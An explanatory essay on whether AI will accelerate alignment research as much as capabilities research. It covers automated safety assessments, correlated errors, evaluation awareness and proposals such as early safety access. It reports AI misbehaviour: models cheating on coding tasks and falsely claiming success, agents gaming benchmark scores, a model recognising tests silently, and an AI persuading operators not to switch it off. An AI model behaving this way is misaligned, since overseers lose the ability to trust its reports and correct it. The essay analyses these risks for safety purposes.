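If an agent proved that an AI trained in a certain way would never resist being switched off, the proof checker Lean could confirm the proof. People would still have to decide whether the definition of "resist" covers everything they are worried about, and whether the AI in the theorem is enough like a real one. For example, an AI that never blocks the off switch might satisfy the definition but still persuade its operators not to use the switch. A mistake in either decision could make a correct theorem useless, or even dangerous if people relied on it.

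Definitions matter in ordinary mathematics too. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis recalls that the real innovation in one of his papers was the language that made its main theorem possible, especially two definitions. Other mathematicians later used that language in a 700-page book. A good definition in mathematics is usually valuable because it makes later work easier. A definition in alignment theory also has to match a real danger, and it could lead to many elegant theorems without doing so.

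If theorists spend 40% of their time on proofs and agents make that part instantaneous, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of about 1.7 times. The real gain could be larger, because faster proofs also help people choose between definitions. A theorist with three candidate definitions could ask an agent to work out the consequences of each overnight, then discard any that lead to absurd results. So the advances of 2026 have probably moved part of alignment theory well up Wehner's ranking, but have done much less for the part that connects the mathematics to real AI systems.

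### Errors that nobody notices

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines a popular plan for automating alignment research. Under this plan, today's agents help people make the next generation of agents safe, those agents help with the generation after that, and so on up to superintelligence. At each step, researchers need an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be convincing but badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are honest.

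Their main reason is that the assessment depends on fuzzy tasks at which human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, researchers can't directly measure how a very capable AI will behave once it has real power. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about the more capable AI.

Combining the evidence is just as difficult. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that agents have written ten papers, each giving some evidence that the next system isn't scheming. If all ten share an assumption that turns out to be false, together they may provide little more evidence than one paper would.

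A calculation with made-up numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that, before reading the papers, researchers think there is a 50% chance that the system is scheming. A study of a safe system always gives a reassuring result, and a study of a scheming system gives one 30% of the time. If the ten studies are independent, a scheming system has a 0.3¹⁰ chance of passing all of them, or about 6 in a million, so ten reassuring papers would let the researchers almost rule out scheming.

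Now suppose that there is a 10% chance that a shared assumption is false, in which case all ten studies would be reassuring whatever the system was like. The probability of scheming after reading the papers is then about

0.1 / (1 + 0.1) = 9%,

or one in eleven. Ten more papers that rely on the same assumption would hardly change it. Every individual paper could be correct about its own experiment, and the researchers would still be far too confident if they treated the papers as independent.

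Human researchers make this mistake too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect automation to make it worse. Copies of one model share training and blind spots, so their errors are more likely to coincide. They may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name the file for a scheming test "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model that it is being tested.

Training can also hide errors, even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. Suppose an agent writes 100 papers, of which 20 contain a mistake reviewers would notice and 5 contain one they would miss. If the company trains the agent to produce work reviewers approve of, the 20 visible mistakes should gradually disappear, but nothing pushes the agent to correct the other 5. The reviewers then see a nearly perfect record and may start to check less carefully.

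The volume of AI-written research would make careful review harder. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates that 10,000 agents could write about a trillion tokens a day, while 1,000 people reading full time would get through about 100 million words, or roughly one part in 10,000. They wouldn't need to read everything, but they would have to trust other AI systems to choose and summarize the important parts.

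Bowkis and colleagues present an argument without measurements, so it is unclear how common these hidden errors would be. Their evidence from existing models mostly concerns errors that people did catch. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. Those figures show that models sometimes present bad work as good, but not that experienced reviewers would miss it.

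### Feedback that is too dangerous to collect

In most sciences, later work eventually exposes errors like these. Many nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and they could safely do so until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. If researchers wrongly believe that a powerful AI is safe, they might not have as much time to correct the error.

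In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team explains the difficulty as a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Suppose a company wants to train an AI to make money. It could let the AI manage an imaginary investment account, then a real one, and finally a whole business. Each step gives more direct feedback and carries more risk, but the company could survive a bad result at any of them.

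The most direct test of alignment would be to give a highly capable AI real power and see whether it abuses that power. If it does, the people running the test may have no chance to correct it. Safer tests are less direct. The safest way to score alignment research is to ask people whether it looks good, but that again misses errors that reviewers can't see.

Fuzzy work on capabilities has less of this problem. Researchers may disagree about whether an idea for a new training method is good, but they can eventually train a model with it and look at the benchmark scores. The experiment may be expensive, and the resulting model may be dangerous for other reasons, but collecting the feedback is usually safe.

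Lermen adds that models can fake good behaviour more easily than ability. A model can't score highly on a difficult mathematics test without solving the problems, but it may behave well in a safety test only because it has recognized the test. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, it found signs that the model had recognized a test in 29% of conversations, although the model said so in only about 1%. Suppressing the relevant activity made misaligned behaviour modestly more common. Awareness of the test therefore seems to explain only part of this model's good behaviour, but that could change as models become more capable.

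The strength of the case for expecting unsafe feedback depends on how suddenly AI improves. One reader of the alignment team's note observed that progress has been rapid but fairly continuous. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, a dangerous tendency might appear while it is still weak enough to study. The note's author agrees that continuity is a central question, along with how much of what researchers learn from today's models will apply to systems more capable than people.

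### Reasons to expect alignment research to keep up

Anthropic's researchers accept that evaluation is difficult, but see this as a reason to change what people work on. Anthropic concluded from its first experiment that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to "designing evals" that agents can work towards without gaming them. Chen and colleagues made a similar point in reply to Bowkis and colleagues. In their experiment, a benchmark decided whether a fix worked, so the agents had no fallible human reviewer to mislead.

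Letting agents search for methods should speed up a lot of useful work, but someone still has to make the fuzzy judgement of whether a benchmark measures the right thing. A mistake in that judgement affects every method that agents develop using the benchmark. Anthropic also concedes that some faults may be so rare or so new that no benchmark for them exists.

Agents may be able to help design evaluations too. Arcadia Impact's alignment team describes an encouraging example in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*. A group of agents reached the maximum score on their assigned measure almost immediately, which the team hadn't intended. They spent the rest of the run designing new measures and working towards those, and eventually produced a correct and useful result. In another of the team's runs, however, a researcher who knew the task well didn't notice that one agent had spent part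 of its time gaming the score. Two runs aren't enough to tell which outcome is more typical.

A reader of Wehner's essay gave a different reason for optimism, arguing that capabilities research may lose its quick feedback. The obvious way to find out whether a new training method makes an AI better at week-long projects is to give it week-long projects. Once models can handle those, researchers will have to test them on projects that take months. Many safety experiments should still take minutes or hours, such as checking whether a model will follow a hidden instruction. Safety research also needs fewer chips, so alignment researchers could run many more experiments in the same time.

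The same reader listed two exceptions: researchers can measure pretraining by how well a model predicts text, and they can measure efficiency without testing for new abilities. Safety experiments are also short partly because researchers can't acceptably run the most informative one. To learn whether an AI behaves well only until it can seize power, they would have to let it become able to do so. The short experiments are indirect, so alignment researchers could run many of them and still disagree about what the results mean.

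Some safety work benefits from quantity even when the quality is low. Research on controlling untrusted AI, for instance, needs many examples of attempted sabotage, and even clumsy attempts are useful for testing a monitor. By contrast, a thousand mediocre ideas for improving pretraining may be worth very little if each takes an expensive experiment to test.

A third possibility is that one large improvement in AI will speed up every area at about the same time. Wehner mentions this as a weakness of his model, since the order in which areas speed up wouldn't matter much if all ten became ten times faster within a few weeks. This could happen if the main obstacle is a general one, such as agents checking their own work carelessly. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a safety researcher argues that AI systems that are still safe could make safety research three to five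 times faster, and thinks a tenfold speed-up would need systems not far beyond the current level.

In 2026, mathematics advanced far more than laboratory biology, which gives some reason to doubt that all fields will speed up together. Alignment and capabilities research have much more in common than mathematics and biology do, so a jump in one is more likely to help the other. But the alignment subfields closest to capabilities research would benefit most. An agent that became excellent at running experiments on AI models would immediately help with interpretability, but would help less with deciding which dangers to look for.

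### What the order would change

Wehner describes two possible futures. In the first, AI makes capabilities research ten times faster in 2030 but doesn't speed up alignment research until 2032, because alignment research depends on new concepts and has poor feedback. During those two years, capabilities research makes 20 years of ordinary progress and alignment research makes two. In the second future, AI speeds up safety research in 2030, but can't speed up capabilities research until larger computers are available in 2032. By then, researchers have solved the most important safety problems.

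Alignment and capabilities research might each make the same total progress by 2040 whichever advances first. But if capabilities advance first, people have to decide how to use very powerful systems while they still lack good methods for making them safe. They could wait, but a company that waits might lose its lead.

One would roughly expect the second future if a shortage of computing power limits capabilities research much more than alignment research, and the first if the quality of feedback matters more. A mixture is also possible. In Wehner's model, tests for dangerous capabilities score well above alignment theory, so researchers could become very good at showing that a system is dangerous some time before they know how to fix it. This would be much safer than not knowing about the danger, as long as somebody had the authority to stop the system's release.

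### Proposals for changing the order

Of the remedies Wehner lists, he is most enthusiastic about safety researchers building tools to automate their own work, though he admits such tools could speed up capabilities research too. He also proposes finding ways to score work on more alignment problems. In his model, if feedback in the safety areas were as good as the capabilities average, their overall score would rise from 5.21 to 6.39, almost level with the 6.45 for capabilities. Researchers could work towards this by building models with known faults for agents to find, or simulated contests between an AI that attempts sabotage and another that tries to catch it.

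The objection is that agents may learn to raise the score without solving the problem. Anthropic reports that in its first experiment, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right. It told the student model to choose that answer and ignore the teacher, although the experiment was meant to show how a student can benefit from a weak teacher. The researchers disqualified this method, but they might miss a subtler trick. Better scores could also draw effort away from dangers that nobody knows how to measure.

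A company could also give its safety researchers early access to new models. Wehner suggests that it might use each model only for safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. If the model made safety research ten times faster, that month would be worth ten months of ordinary work. Wehner also suggests that the company could promise a fixed share of its computing power to automated safety research.

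The advantage would often be smaller than this, because the capabilities team would still have the previous model. If the old model makes research eight times faster and the new one ten times, a month's head start gives alignment researchers the equivalent of only two extra months of ordinary work. The company would also give up a month of competitive advantage, and it would be tempted to shorten the delay whenever a rival was close behind. A promise to reserve a share of computing power for alignment research might last longer, but it would help least in alignment theory, where researchers already have all the chips they need.

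Another proposal is to train models in the conceptual reasoning that alignment research needs. Greenblatt and Julian Stastny argue that an AI fit to take over alignment research must be good at messy conceptual questions as well as experiments. They would rather hand the work to a less capable system with these skills than wait for a more powerful one. Wehner suggests that safety researchers publish their failed experiments and record their discussions, which would give models more of this reasoning to learn from.

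Critics worry that the same training would also speed up capabilities research. Asking a model to think step by step, for example, began as a simple way to get better answers and later helped inspire reasoning models that are much better at programming. Supporters of the proposal reply that practice in philosophy is unlikely to help an AI design a more efficient model, and that companies already put enormous effort into general reasoning. Experiments on transfer between fields suggest that they are right about advanced skills, which mostly seem to need practice in the field itself. Grading the answers is a harder problem. If people reward the arguments they find convincing, the model may learn to be convincing about alignment without being right.

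The most direct response is to slow down capabilities research, through regulation or by persuading companies to hold back. Carlsmith considers such restraint very important even if agents can automate alignment research, because the agents will need time to do it. Slowing down also works whichever subfield turns out to be the bottleneck, so nobody has to predict which one it will be.

*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* ("p doom" means the probability of an AI catastrophe) describes a weakness of voluntary restraint. Cautious companies adopt safety measures and slow down while reckless ones ignore them and move ahead, so the leading company is more likely to be reckless. This is less of a concern for safety methods that cost little or improve a product, since even a reckless company has a reason to use those. Regulation could apply the same limits to everyone, but governments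 would have to agree on them and find ways to detect secret research, including in other countries.
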